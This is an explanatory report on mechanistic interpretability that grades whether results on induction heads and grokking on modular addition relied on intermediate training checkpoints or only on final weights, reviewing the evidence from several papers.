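# Which landmark interpretability results used training history and which used only final weights

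## What final weights contain, what training history adds, and how the six results are graded

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal computations. Its best-known results include induction heads (components that continue repeated patterns in text), an account of how small networks learn modular addition, a map of the parts of GPT-2 Small that choose the right name to finish a sentence, evidence that a model trained on Othello moves represents the board, the features that sparse autoencoders extract from language models, and Anthropic's attribution graphs for its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some claims in this work rest on copies of a network saved during training, while others rest on the finished network alone. This difference matters for developmental interpretability, a research programme that explains networks by studying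 how their structure forms during training, because the case for that programme depends on how much researchers can already learn from the finished network.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that researchers have generally prioritized describing the mechanisms in trained networks over explaining how and why those mechanisms form. Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that a real science of AI has to study the training process. Whether a particular claim needs evidence from training history depends on what the claim is about.

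### Basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets. At each training step, a program measures the loss, which is how wrong the network's outputs are on a small batch of examples, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The update is w(t+1) = w(t) − η·g(t), where w(t) is the list of all the weights at step t, g(t) is the gradient of the loss averaged over the batch, and η is a small number that sets the size of the shift.

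In this report, "final weights" means a network's parameters when training ends, plus anything one can compute by running or editing that one network. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some training step, and "training history" means the sequence of intermediate checkpoints from one run. For example, Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open language models, comes with 154 checkpoints per model, most of them 1,000 steps apart according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026).

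To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose someone trains a small language model on strings of letters and brackets, then tests it on strings that stop just before a closing bracket. After "( [ a b", the correct next character is "]", because "[" is the most recent bracket still open.

The bracket model is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It splits its input into tokens (here, single characters) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it, so the stream after any layer equals the input plus everything the components have added so far. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "( [ a b", one head might carry the type of the open bracket from the position of "[" to the position of "b", where the model predicts the next token. The model then computes logits,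 the scores it gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. In this example, the logit of "]" might be 7 and that of ")" might be 2.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, unlike the weights, which stay the same for all inputs. "Inside a square bracket" could be a feature of the bracket model. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as the head that fetches the bracket type and a later component that raises the logit for the matching bracket.

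To check whether such a description is right, researchers often begin with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. If a probe can recover the nesting depth from the residual stream at "b", the information is present there, but the model may not use it. Researchers can then use ablation, which removes or neutralises a component to see what the model loses. For example, they can set the head's output to zero and check whether the gap of 5 between the two logits disappears. The result can depend heavily on the neutral value chosen. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with resampled ones led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

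Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another input. For example, we can run the bracket model on "[ ( a b", record the head's output, and insert it into the run on "( [ a b". If the model now predicts ")", the head's output carries the bracket type. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define the effect as the score in the normal run minus the score in the patched run. If the score is the gap in favour of "]" and it falls from 5 to −4, the effect is 9.

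### What the final weights settle

Probing, ablation and patching all work on a single finished network. That can be enough because, once the architecture is fixed, the weights determine every activation and output for any input. They also determine the result of every possible ablation or patch, since each is another calculation with the same weights. If two training runs ended in identical weights, no experiment on the finished models could distinguish them, except for rounding differences between machines. Any statement about what the finished model computes must therefore be true of both or of neither. Training history can still be evidence for such a statement, though it isn't part of the computation.

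Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network's properties supervene on its low-level mathematical facts, meaning the properties cannot differ unless those facts do. They also distinguish a model from the system around it. A language model only returns probabilities for the next token, while the system samples from those probabilities and may run searches or call other tools. Two products with identical weights can therefore behave differently, so the argument applies only to the network.

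A network's final weights determine how it behaves now, but they only partly determine how it will respond to more training. Many training programs use an optimiser called Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients, separate from the weights, and uses them to compute each update. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) slightly disturbed a small model at various checkpoints, continued training for 200 steps on the same batches, and measured how far the updates had drifted from those of an undisturbed copy. Disturbing the weights produced an average distance of 0.505, and disturbing only Adam's stored averages produced 0.507 or 0.529, depending on which averages.

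Final weights do not determine how, when or why a mechanism formed, because different training histories can produce the same weights. A model with a single weight could reach the value 5 by climbing from 0, or by overshooting to 6 and coming back. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed that, in real training, two datasets with no examples in common can lead to the same weights, to within an arbitrarily small difference. Each update depends only on an average over a batch, so one can look for another batch with nearly the same average and swap it in. Ordinary runs are unlikely to coincide like this by chance, and final weights often do hold clues to their history. For example, a model that recites a long passage word for word almost certainly trained on it. But the swap leaves the whole sequence of weights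 practically unchanged, so even a full set of checkpoints does not determine which data produced them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* credits Wesley Salmon with distinguishing "etiological" explanation, which traces an event's causal history, from "constitutive" explanation, which describes the internal mechanism. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses memory as an example. How children become able to recall episodes from their lives is an etiological question, while how human beings encode such memories is a constitutive one. A network's final weights determine the answers to constitutive questions about it, but not to etiological ones.

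A single word can make claims about both the final weights and the training history. Naomi Saphra uses one such word, "vestigial", in *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay arguing that researchers should check their interpretations against intermediate checkpoints. A vestigial component does nothing useful now and is left over from an earlier stage of training. The final weights are enough to check only the first claim. Biderman and colleagues discuss selective neurons in image classifiers, which respond to one class of output and once looked like promising units of explanation. Leavitt and Morcos reported in 2021 that these neurons damage performance, and Ranadive and colleagues showed in 2023 that they are a remnant of early training. The 2023 finding explains why the neurons exist, but the 2021 finding had already given researchers reason to stop relying on them to understand the finished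 classifier.

### When the weights are too hard to read

Even when final weights determine an answer in principle, researchers may not be able to work it out from them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a paradox of the field that researchers can measure and alter every number in a network exactly but still do not understand the network as a whole.

Many explanations can fit the same final weights, even in a very small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They checked every possible sub-network and found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. Each of these allowed on average about 536 consistent readings of its units as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms, searched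 the network for places that matched, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000.

Large models show at least some of the same ambiguity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* finds that, in language models from three families, alternative groups of neurons are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

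For the most part, this ambiguity does not show that checkpoints are needed. All 85 circuits come from one set of weights, and the ambiguity arises because any sub-network that gets the answers right by itself passes the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* would class such a circuit as a "how-possibly" explanation, one that describes parts that could produce the behaviour, until someone shows that they do. Méloux and colleagues discuss two remedies, stricter causal criteria and the use of several criteria together, and neither requires a checkpoint.

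Training history helps in a narrower set of cases, where rival explanations of the finished model imply different courses of training. *Interpretability Creationism* gives an example about grammar. In some language models, words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure also have similar internal representations. This may be because the model builds up phrases hierarchically, or simply because closely related words tend to occur together. Saphra favours the hierarchical explanation because models encode mostly local information early in training, then learn longer dependencies more easily if these can be built from short, familiar phrases. This evidence is only moderate support, because a model could learn in that order and later settle on another strategy. Barez and colleagues also note that the components carrying out an algorithm can change during training while the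 algorithm persists. An intervention on the finished model that separated the effects of grammatical closeness and co-occurrence would give more direct evidence, if someone could design a clean one.

According to Barez and colleagues, Saphra holds that researchers can fully understand a model's internals only in light of their development. This is close to true by definition if full understanding includes knowing where a structure came from, but it is too strong as a claim about what the finished model computes. In the essay itself, Saphra is more careful and grants that static analysis can establish simple claims, such as that certain neurons activate when certain properties are present.

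### Five kinds of evidence

Much of the case for studying training draws on evidence that doesn't involve intermediate checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues, for example, discuss following one run step by step and comparing runs under different conditions as complementary ways to study training. Both are useful, but crediting checkpoints with the results of both would exaggerate what checkpoints contribute. This report distinguishes five kinds of evidence and counts only intermediate checkpoints as training history.

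- Intermediate checkpoints are saved copies from successive steps of one run. They can show when something appeared, in what order, and whether it later changed or disappeared.
- An untrained baseline is a network of the same architecture with random weights. It shows whether a method finds "structure" where training has put none. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that break activations into candidate features) gave plausible interpretations of networks that had never trained. A run's own starting weights can serve as the baseline, but so can any fresh random copy.
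- Repeated runs use the same recipe with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They show whether a finding belongs to the recipe or to one network. The layers containing the attention heads that matter most for telling apart the senses of a word, for instance, vary from seed to seed.
- Altered runs change the data, the architecture or some other part of the recipe. These are experiments on training itself, and they carry most of the weight in claims about causes. When researchers suppressed grammar-related attention patterns during the training of a language model, the grammatical ability that normally follows those patterns came later, as Barez and colleagues recount.
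- Before-and-after fine-tuning pairs consist of a finished model and the same model after further training on a narrower task. The comparison shows what the extra training changed overall, and nothing about the steps in between.

Some experiments combine these. In a forked run, researchers start several continuations from one checkpoint, change a single factor, and compare the resulting models. The evidence comes from the differences between the branches, so forked runs belong with repeated or altered runs. As Saphra writes in *Interpretability Creationism*, "Causal claims require interventions!" Watching two things appear together in a series of checkpoints is observation, however closely the checkpoints are spaced.

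### The deletion test

Each result's grade depends on how much support its claim would lose if every intermediate checkpoint were deleted, along with every number and curve computed from the weights partway through training. The final weights and the other four kinds of evidence would remain. Checkpoints are *essential* if the claim would lose its main support, *corroborating* if it would still stand but with less support, and *unused* if it never drew on them.

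The test concerns the evidence for a claim, regardless of how someone came upon the idea. If a plot over training first drew a researcher's attention to a component, and ablation of the finished model then established what the component does, the claim about what it does still stands without the plot. The grades also don't rank evidence by quality. Checkpoints can be essential to a claim and still support it poorly, and a claim made without them may need revision once someone examines them.

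Saphra's essay includes a claim that required checkpoints. Saphra's coauthors had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. The group suspected that runs were getting trapped in separate regions of the loss surface, but one cluster might instead have consisted of slower runs that would eventually move to the other. The finished models alone were consistent with both explanations. Several checkpoints settled the question by showing that models central to either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on.

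A paper usually makes several claims, so the test applies to each one separately, and one paper can receive all three grades. For example, the bracket model's makers might have trained it for 20,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, and published four claims about one attention head.

| Claim | Support left after deletion | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The head carries the type of the open bracket to the point of prediction | All of it: patching and ablation in the finished model | Unused |
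| The head finds the bracket that is still open, rather than the most recent opening bracket | Most of it: on strings like "( [ a ] b", where the two rules disagree, the finished model picks ")" 94 per cent of the time, and patching ties the choice to this head. Lost: the sight of early errors fading as the head's attention shifted | Corroborating |
| The head took on this role between steps 6,000 and 8,000 | None | Essential |
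| The change in the head caused the model's accuracy on nested brackets to rise | None: the only evidence was that both happened between steps 6,000 and 8,000 | Essential |

The causal claim in the last row is the weakest of the four, since some other change in the same 2,000 steps could have produced both effects. Suppose the makers now train a second model with that head disabled from the start, and the finished model never masters nested brackets. The causal claim then has better support. Because this altered run survives the deletion, the grade for checkpoints drops from essential to corroborating.

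## Induction heads: found in finished models, tied to in-context learning through checkpoints

Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and the model has just read "A" again, an induction head raises the logit of "B". Researchers at Anthropic worked out how these heads operate in 2021 by analysing the weights of a finished model. In 2022 they argued, largely from checkpoints, that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, meaning the fall in a model's prediction loss for tokens later in the context. The account of the circuit has held up well, but later work has narrowed the claim about in-context learning.

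### How the circuit continues a pattern

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value at each position i as linear functions of the residual stream vector x_i. The head scores an earlier position j by taking the dot product of i's query and j's key, (W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j), where W_Q and W_K are weight matrices. It converts these scores into attention weights A_ij, which add up to 1 for each i. Its output at position i is the sum over j of A_ij W_O W_V x_j, where W_V and W_O are two more weight matrices. So W_Q and W_K determine where the head attends, and W_V and W_O determine what it copies from there.

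In "A B ... A", two heads in different layers work together:

1. At B's position, a head in an earlier layer attends one position back, to A, and adds A's identity to B's residual stream. This is the previous-token head. It writes in different directions from those that encode B, so the position now holds both "this token is B" and "the token before this one is A".
2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query from A. Its keys depend on the "token before this one" information, so the key at B's position is the best match.
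3. The induction head attends to B's position, reads B's own identity there, and adds a vector that raises the logit of B.

This works for any A and B, including sequences that never occurred in training. A one-layer model can't do it, because a head's attention score for B's position would depend only on B and the current token. An earlier layer has to add A's identity to B's position first.

### Finding the circuit in the weights

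Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found this circuit in a finished transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. Without MLP layers, which transform the vector at each position separately, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens once the attention weights are fixed (leaving aside a normalisation step). One can therefore split the logits into a sum with one term for each path from the input through the heads to the output.

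Each path corresponds to a product of weight matrices that anyone can calculate without running the model. Let W_E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and W_U the matrix that turns vectors into logits, and let W_O′ and W_V′ belong to the previous-token head. The induction head then has a copying matrix and a matching matrix:

- Copying: W_U W_O W_V W_E. Each entry gives the effect of attending to one token on the logit of another.
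- Matching: W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_O′ W_V′ W_E. Each entry gives how strongly one current token attends to a position that comes just after some other token.

If the account above is right, both matrices should give higher scores to pairs of identical tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has around 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarised them with eigenvalues. If M is a matrix and Mv = λv, then v is an eigenvector of M and λ is its eigenvalue. When λ is positive, the combination of tokens in v raises its own scores. With only two tokens, for example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) raises each token's own score most and has eigenvalues 4 and 2. The matrix with rows (1, 3) and (3, 1) raises the other token's score most and has eigenvalues 4 and −2.

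A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and Elhage and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the copying matrices of randomly initialised heads. In the trained model, every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues in both its matrices. This is good evidence of copying, but it isn't proof in every case, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

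This evidence may be circular, because the researchers had chosen these heads for their strong connection to the previous-token head. They measured this connection by the size of the product W_Qᵀ W_K W_O′ W_V′, relative to the sizes of its two factors and to the value expected for random matrices. But a large product need not have positive eigenvalues, so the matching result was still informative. The researchers also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless, and the heads attended to the positions the theory predicted.

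The team later found a bug in the code that measured these connections. The corrected diagram still shows the reliance on the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The real circuit is therefore somewhat more complicated than the three steps above, and a replication reported by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives an idea of how much. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token avoided 99 per cent of the increase in loss caused by ablating the head. Replacing the induction head's attention with a simple matching rule avoided about 65 per cent, and letting the rule match on two preceding tokens added another 10.

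The evidence for the induction-head circuit comes from a finished model's weights and its behaviour on chosen inputs, not from checkpoints. Random weights served as a baseline, and one-layer models as a comparison. The correction also required only a new calculation on the same weights.

### From the circuit to in-context learning

Most language models have MLP layers, which Elhage and colleagues' method could not fully analyze. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) therefore used more indirect evidence from the training of 34 transformers. They defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random sequences, attends to the token that followed the current token last time and raises that token's logit.

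Their models included small transformers of one to six layers, with and without MLP layers, and a "full-scale" series from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They saved 200 checkpoints for each small model and 14 or 15 for each full-scale model. They trained each model once, using the same examples in the same order for all models trained on the same dataset. They also trained a few models with the small architectures on internet books instead, and these developed in much the same way.

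Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's average loss on the 50th token of a text with its average loss on the 500th. If the loss is 2.9 at token 50 and 2.5 at token 500, the score is 0.4 (the paper sometimes gives it with the opposite sign). The loss is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so a gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

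In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score was under 0.15 nats early in training, then jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there. Olsson and colleagues place the jump between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, although they give 1 to 3 billion for the small models. Induction heads formed during the same window, and the loss curve, which otherwise flattened steadily, had a visible bump there. The one-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

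The models' predictions changed as one would expect from induction heads. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, they became better at finishing "Dursleys", which had appeared before, and worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice. General improvement would not easily explain this new mistake.

Still, these observations leave other explanations open. Olsson and colleagues point out that the jump might mark when models learn to combine heads across layers in general. Induction heads would then be only one result of that change, and other mechanisms could account for much of the improvement. The timing is also much less precise in the full-scale models, because the researchers saved those checkpoints at doubling intervals. Although the score stays near 0.4 for the rest of training, the mechanisms behind it could change. A model's loss at token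 50 continues to fall, so maintaining the same score may require harder kinds of prediction. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their case stronger for the moment of the jump than for the end of training.

### Changing when induction heads can form

To go beyond correlation, the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In a "smeared key" model, each head h blends the key at every position with the key one position earlier:

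k_j^h ← σ(α^h) k_j^h + (1 − σ(α^h)) k_(j−1)^h

Here k_j^h is the head's key at position j, and α^h is a number the model learns for that head. The function σ maps α^h to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α^h) is 1, the head is an ordinary attention head. When it is near 0, the key at B's position is almost entirely A's key, so a later A will match it without a previous-token head. The model blends only the keys, so the head still copies B.

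If induction heads drive in-context learning, this change should produce it in one-layer models, and it did. The change should also make the jump happen earlier in models that could already form induction heads, and the jump did come earlier in the two-layer smeared-key model than in an otherwise identical control. Both models followed the same training schedule, so the schedule is unlikely to have caused the jump. It was otherwise a plausible cause because the learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens.

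Measuring in-context learning in the finished one-layer models is enough to see the difference between them. But both two-layer models end up with the ability, so checkpoints are needed to see which got it sooner. Neither result is strong evidence about large models, where many other mechanisms could exist alongside induction heads.

### Ablations and examples

Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time from the small models and measured in-context learning again. They repeated this at every checkpoint, which brought the total to more than 50,000 ablations. For each one, they recorded all the model's attention patterns, then ran the model again with those patterns fixed and one head's output set to zero. This tests what the head contributes directly, without changing where later heads attend.

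In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. Ablating most other heads increased the in-context learning score, apparently because the damaged models got worse at predictions that didn't need the context, leaving more for in-context learning to improve. The evidence is less clear for models with MLP layers, because removing a head can disrupt later calculations in ways that have little to do with its normal role.

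For the larger models, the paper gives examples. In the model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that met the definition on random sequences also did more abstract work. One attended to the matching word in another language when the model read the same sentence in English, French and German. Another put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category in a made-up list where, for example, a month followed by an animal was labelled 0 and a colour followed by a fruit was labelled 3. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than copy, but they provide little evidence of how much in-context learning these heads account for.

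### Grading the six arguments

Olsson and colleagues organise their case as six arguments. The smeared-key argument takes up two rows below because its two results have different grades.

| Argument | Support left without checkpoints | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Induction heads and in-context learning appear in the same window | Very little: finished models with more than one layer have both, and one-layer models have no induction heads and little in-context learning | Essential |
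| 2a. Smeared keys give one-layer models in-context learning | All of it: a comparison of finished models | Unused |
| 2b. Smeared keys make the jump come earlier in a two-layer model | None | Essential |
| 3. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduces in-context learning | All of it, for the finished models | Unused |
| 4. Induction heads in large models also translate and match abstract patterns | All of it: attention patterns and logit effects in a finished model | Unused |
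| 5. The mechanism explains why induction heads should help | All of it: the analysis of weights, and the fact that more context gives the heads more examples to match | Unused |
| 6. Small and large models are so alike that the mechanism is probably the same | Some: every size above one layer has induction heads and a similar final score. Lost: the shared jump and the similar course of training | Essential |

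Argument 6 is the hardest to grade because much of the similarity between small and large models is in how they train. The finished models alone would show only that induction heads and in-context learning exist at every size. The grade for Argument 3 applies to the finished models. The researchers also report that induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the jump onwards, a finding that requires checkpoints.

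How much the paper's main claim relies on checkpoints therefore depends on the size of the model. In small attention-only models, checkpoints corroborate the strong case already made by ablations and weight analysis. In large models, they are essential to the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. The paper describes its evidence for larger models with MLP layers as correlational.

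Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the full-scale series. The compute needed for a full set grows roughly with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, since larger models have more heads and each run takes more compute. Repeating the set at 14 or 15 checkpoints multiplies that again. Ablating only the finished models would have taken a small fraction of the compute and supplied the more direct evidence that was missing.

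### What ablations show in larger models

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs contain a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates. They ran ablations on 12 finished language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

Suppose a prompt contains ten words, each followed by its opposite, and then an eleventh word. To find function vector heads, the researchers shuffle the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on correct prompts for the same task. The head's function vector score is the resulting gain in the model's score for the right answer, so a high score means the head can convey the task when the examples don't.

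In each model, Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2 per cent of heads on each measure. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by only 5 to 15 per cent in the rest. But heads in one group tended to score well on the other measure, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile. Ablating induction heads could therefore do damage simply by removing heads that also carry function vectors.

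To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while leaving the top function vector heads alone, and then did the reverse. They measured few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly after seeing ten examples of a task. In models above one billion parameters, removing the induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing the function vector heads lowered it much more, and the gap grew with model size.

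This doesn't directly contradict the 2022 claim, because Olsson and colleagues explicitly studied the fall in loss across the context. On that measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got bigger. But the 2022 paper doesn't show that induction heads explain how large models learn tasks from examples. This is easy to miss because people often use "in-context learning" for both the fall in loss and learning tasks from examples.

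The new ablations also leave the original claim about large models unproven. Removing induction heads can do more harm than removing function vector heads even if induction heads don't account for most in-context learning. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head didn't change the loss measure much more than removing random heads did, which seems at odds with the strong effects that Olsson and colleagues found in small models. Differences in method might explain this. Yin and Steinhardt spared heads that ranked highly on both measures and replaced outputs with averages, whereas Olsson and colleagues set outputs to zero with the attention patterns frozen.

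None of these ablations needed checkpoints, but Yin and Steinhardt did need them to find that many function vector heads begin as induction heads. One such head had a high induction score earlier in training, which fell as its function vector score rose. They never saw a function vector head turn into an induction head. They speculate that induction makes function vectors easier to learn. One could test this by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function vector heads still form, or form later.

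### Why the change is abrupt

Olsson and colleagues showed when induction heads form but couldn't fully explain why they form so suddenly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied this in two-layer attention-only transformers in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). Each input contained two labelled images of handwritten characters, then a third image from the same class as one of them, and the model had to give the matching label. The researchers assigned labels at random in every sequence, so memorising which label goes with which character didn't help.

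The models first plateaued at about 50 per cent accuracy. They had learned to pick one of the two labels in the context but not to match the characters. Then the loss dropped sharply, accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent, and induction heads appeared.

Several heads in the second layer became induction heads. Removing any single head except the strongest made almost no difference to accuracy, and removing the strongest lowered it by only about one percentage point. When Singh and colleagues kept only the strongest head and turned off the rest of the layer, accuracy was still about 98 per cent, and several other heads also did well alone. The heads were redundant. Ablating heads one at a time can hide this redundancy, but another experiment on the same finished model can reveal it.

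To explain the sudden drop, the researchers used "clamping", fixing some activations at chosen values throughout training while the rest of the network learns. In a simplified example, a model has to make the product of three numbers, abc, equal to a target T, and its loss is ½(T − abc)². The gradient with respect to a is −(T − abc)bc, so if b and c are both 0.1, a learns at a hundredth of the speed it would if they were both 1 and the error was the same. When all three start small, they hardly change at first, then speed up each other's learning as they grow. If b and c are fixed at their final values, the plateau disappears and a approaches its target smoothly.

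The induction circuit behaved similarly. Giving the model a perfect previous-token attention pattern from the start barely changed the sudden drop in loss. Supplying the first layer's entire computation shortened the drop from about 200,000 training iterations to about 75,000. When the researchers supplied the whole matching operation, so that the model only had to learn to copy the label, the loss fell smoothly with no plateau.

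From these runs, Singh and colleagues identified three parts that have to develop together: passing information forward from the previous token, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label. They could then explain delays in the drop. More character classes slowed the matching, and more labels slowed the copying.

Clamping alters the training run, so clamped runs can support causal claims. But the evidence is still loss curves over training, so explaining the drop requires intermediate measurements.

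For the 2022 claim, the experiments mainly help explain why a smoothly trained network can change so quickly. They don't test how much of a language model's in-context learning comes from induction heads, because the models could solve the task only by using the context. They also don't rule out a shared cause in language models. For instance, passing information forward from the previous token could help other mechanisms as well as induction.

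### Whether the early picture lasts

Even if induction heads cause the early jump, the finished model may work differently. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) had already shown in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that a model's ability to use the context can disappear. They trained transformers on synthetic data where a model could answer correctly using either examples in its context or associations stored in its weights. Models first learned to use the context and later relied on stored associations, while the training loss continued to fall. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets.

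The claim that in-context learning fades requires evidence from checkpoints. But someone who studied only an early checkpoint would describe a strategy that is no longer the finished model's main one.

The result does not refute the 2022 paper. In Olsson and colleagues' language models, the in-context learning score stayed high to the end of training, and ordinary text contains many patterns that no model could have stored in advance. But the result strengthens their warning about the end of training, because it shows that an early mechanism can fade while the loss keeps improving.

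In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (June 2026), Xu looked for a similar change inside the induction circuit. Xu examined up to ten checkpoints of three language models with about one billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. At every checkpoint, Xu tested every head on random sequences containing a repeated token, and counted a head as part of the induction circuit if its attention to the correct position was at least 50 times a baseline.

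Induction appeared early in all three models, by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 10 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. OLMoE's first public checkpoint was at 20 billion tokens. Two-thirds of the heads in each final circuit had passed the test within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training. On its own, this suggests the circuit was nearly complete by then.

But many of the early heads didn't last, and others joined later. Xu divided the number of heads that belonged to both the earliest circuit and the final one by the number that belonged to either. This overlap was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo, and 0.29 in OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when the threshold was changed from 50 to other values between 30 and 100. In OLMo the overlap was low only because heads joined, while the other two models also lost some of their strongest early heads. One head in OLMoE fell from 156 times the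 baseline to the baseline.

The final circuits contained only three or four heads, so one head changes these ratios substantially. Each model was also trained only once, and another run might well lose or keep different heads. The exact ratios matter less than the fact that the circuits' membership changed in all three models.

A head can stop showing the induction pattern and still help with induction, so Xu also ablated the heads that had dropped out. In Pythia, removing these heads soon after they formed cut accuracy on the repeated sequences by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them from the finished model made no meaningful difference. By then they had become "attention sinks", heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. In OLMoE, removing the heads that had dropped out still cut the finished model's accuracy by 4 points. The two strongest of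 these heads now attended to earlier copies of the current token, and removing just one of them cut accuracy by 3.1 points.

Xu explains this by treating the search for earlier copies as a step in the induction mechanism. The circuit Elhage and colleagues described has no such step, since its induction head finds B directly through information the previous-token head wrote there. So the ablations show that these OLMoE heads still matter, but their exact contribution is less certain. The effects are also measured against a low baseline, as the finished models got only about 4 to 5 per cent of the repeated sequences right.

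Xu's results matter for the 2022 claim because they show that a model can learn induction early and keep it while some of the heads responsible are replaced. Researchers who want to know which heads perform induction in a finished model therefore have to test that model. If they identified induction heads in an early checkpoint of Pythia 1B, then ablated only the ones that had stopped performing induction by the end of training, the finished model's behavior would not change, and they might wrongly conclude that it did not use induction.

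## Grokking on modular addition: an algorithm read from final weights, then tracked backwards

Grokking happens when a network memorises its training examples but does badly on new ones until much later in training. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it, in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained one case by working out from the final weights the algorithm a network had learned for modular addition. They then used this knowledge to measure the network's earlier checkpoints.

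As with induction heads, researchers identified the mechanism from the final weights and its timing from checkpoints. But here they had to analyze the finished network first, because the checkpoint measurements track the mechanism they found there.

### The task and the network

The task was addition modulo 113, or adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda and colleagues trained a model on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest.

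The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It read "a b =" and predicted the answer at the "=" token. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. Each epoch was a single step because every update used the whole set.

The researchers also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight stays large only if the gradient keeps pushing it back up, so weight decay gradually removes weights that do little to reduce the loss.

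Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent, while test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100 per cent. Five runs with different random seeds all followed this pattern.

### How the finished network adds

The numbers 0 to 112 can be spaced evenly around a circle, with number a at angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times counting from 0 to 112 goes round the circle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. Because a full turn leads back to the start, the resulting angle matches the remainder of the sum after division by 113.

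The network does the following for several frequencies at once:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). This is only a lookup table with 113 entries, so the network doesn't have to learn sines and cosines in general.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply and combine these values according to the angle-addition identities: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
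3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)). This is 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other.
4. The network adds up these scores over its frequencies, giving more weight to some than to others, and the totals are the logits.

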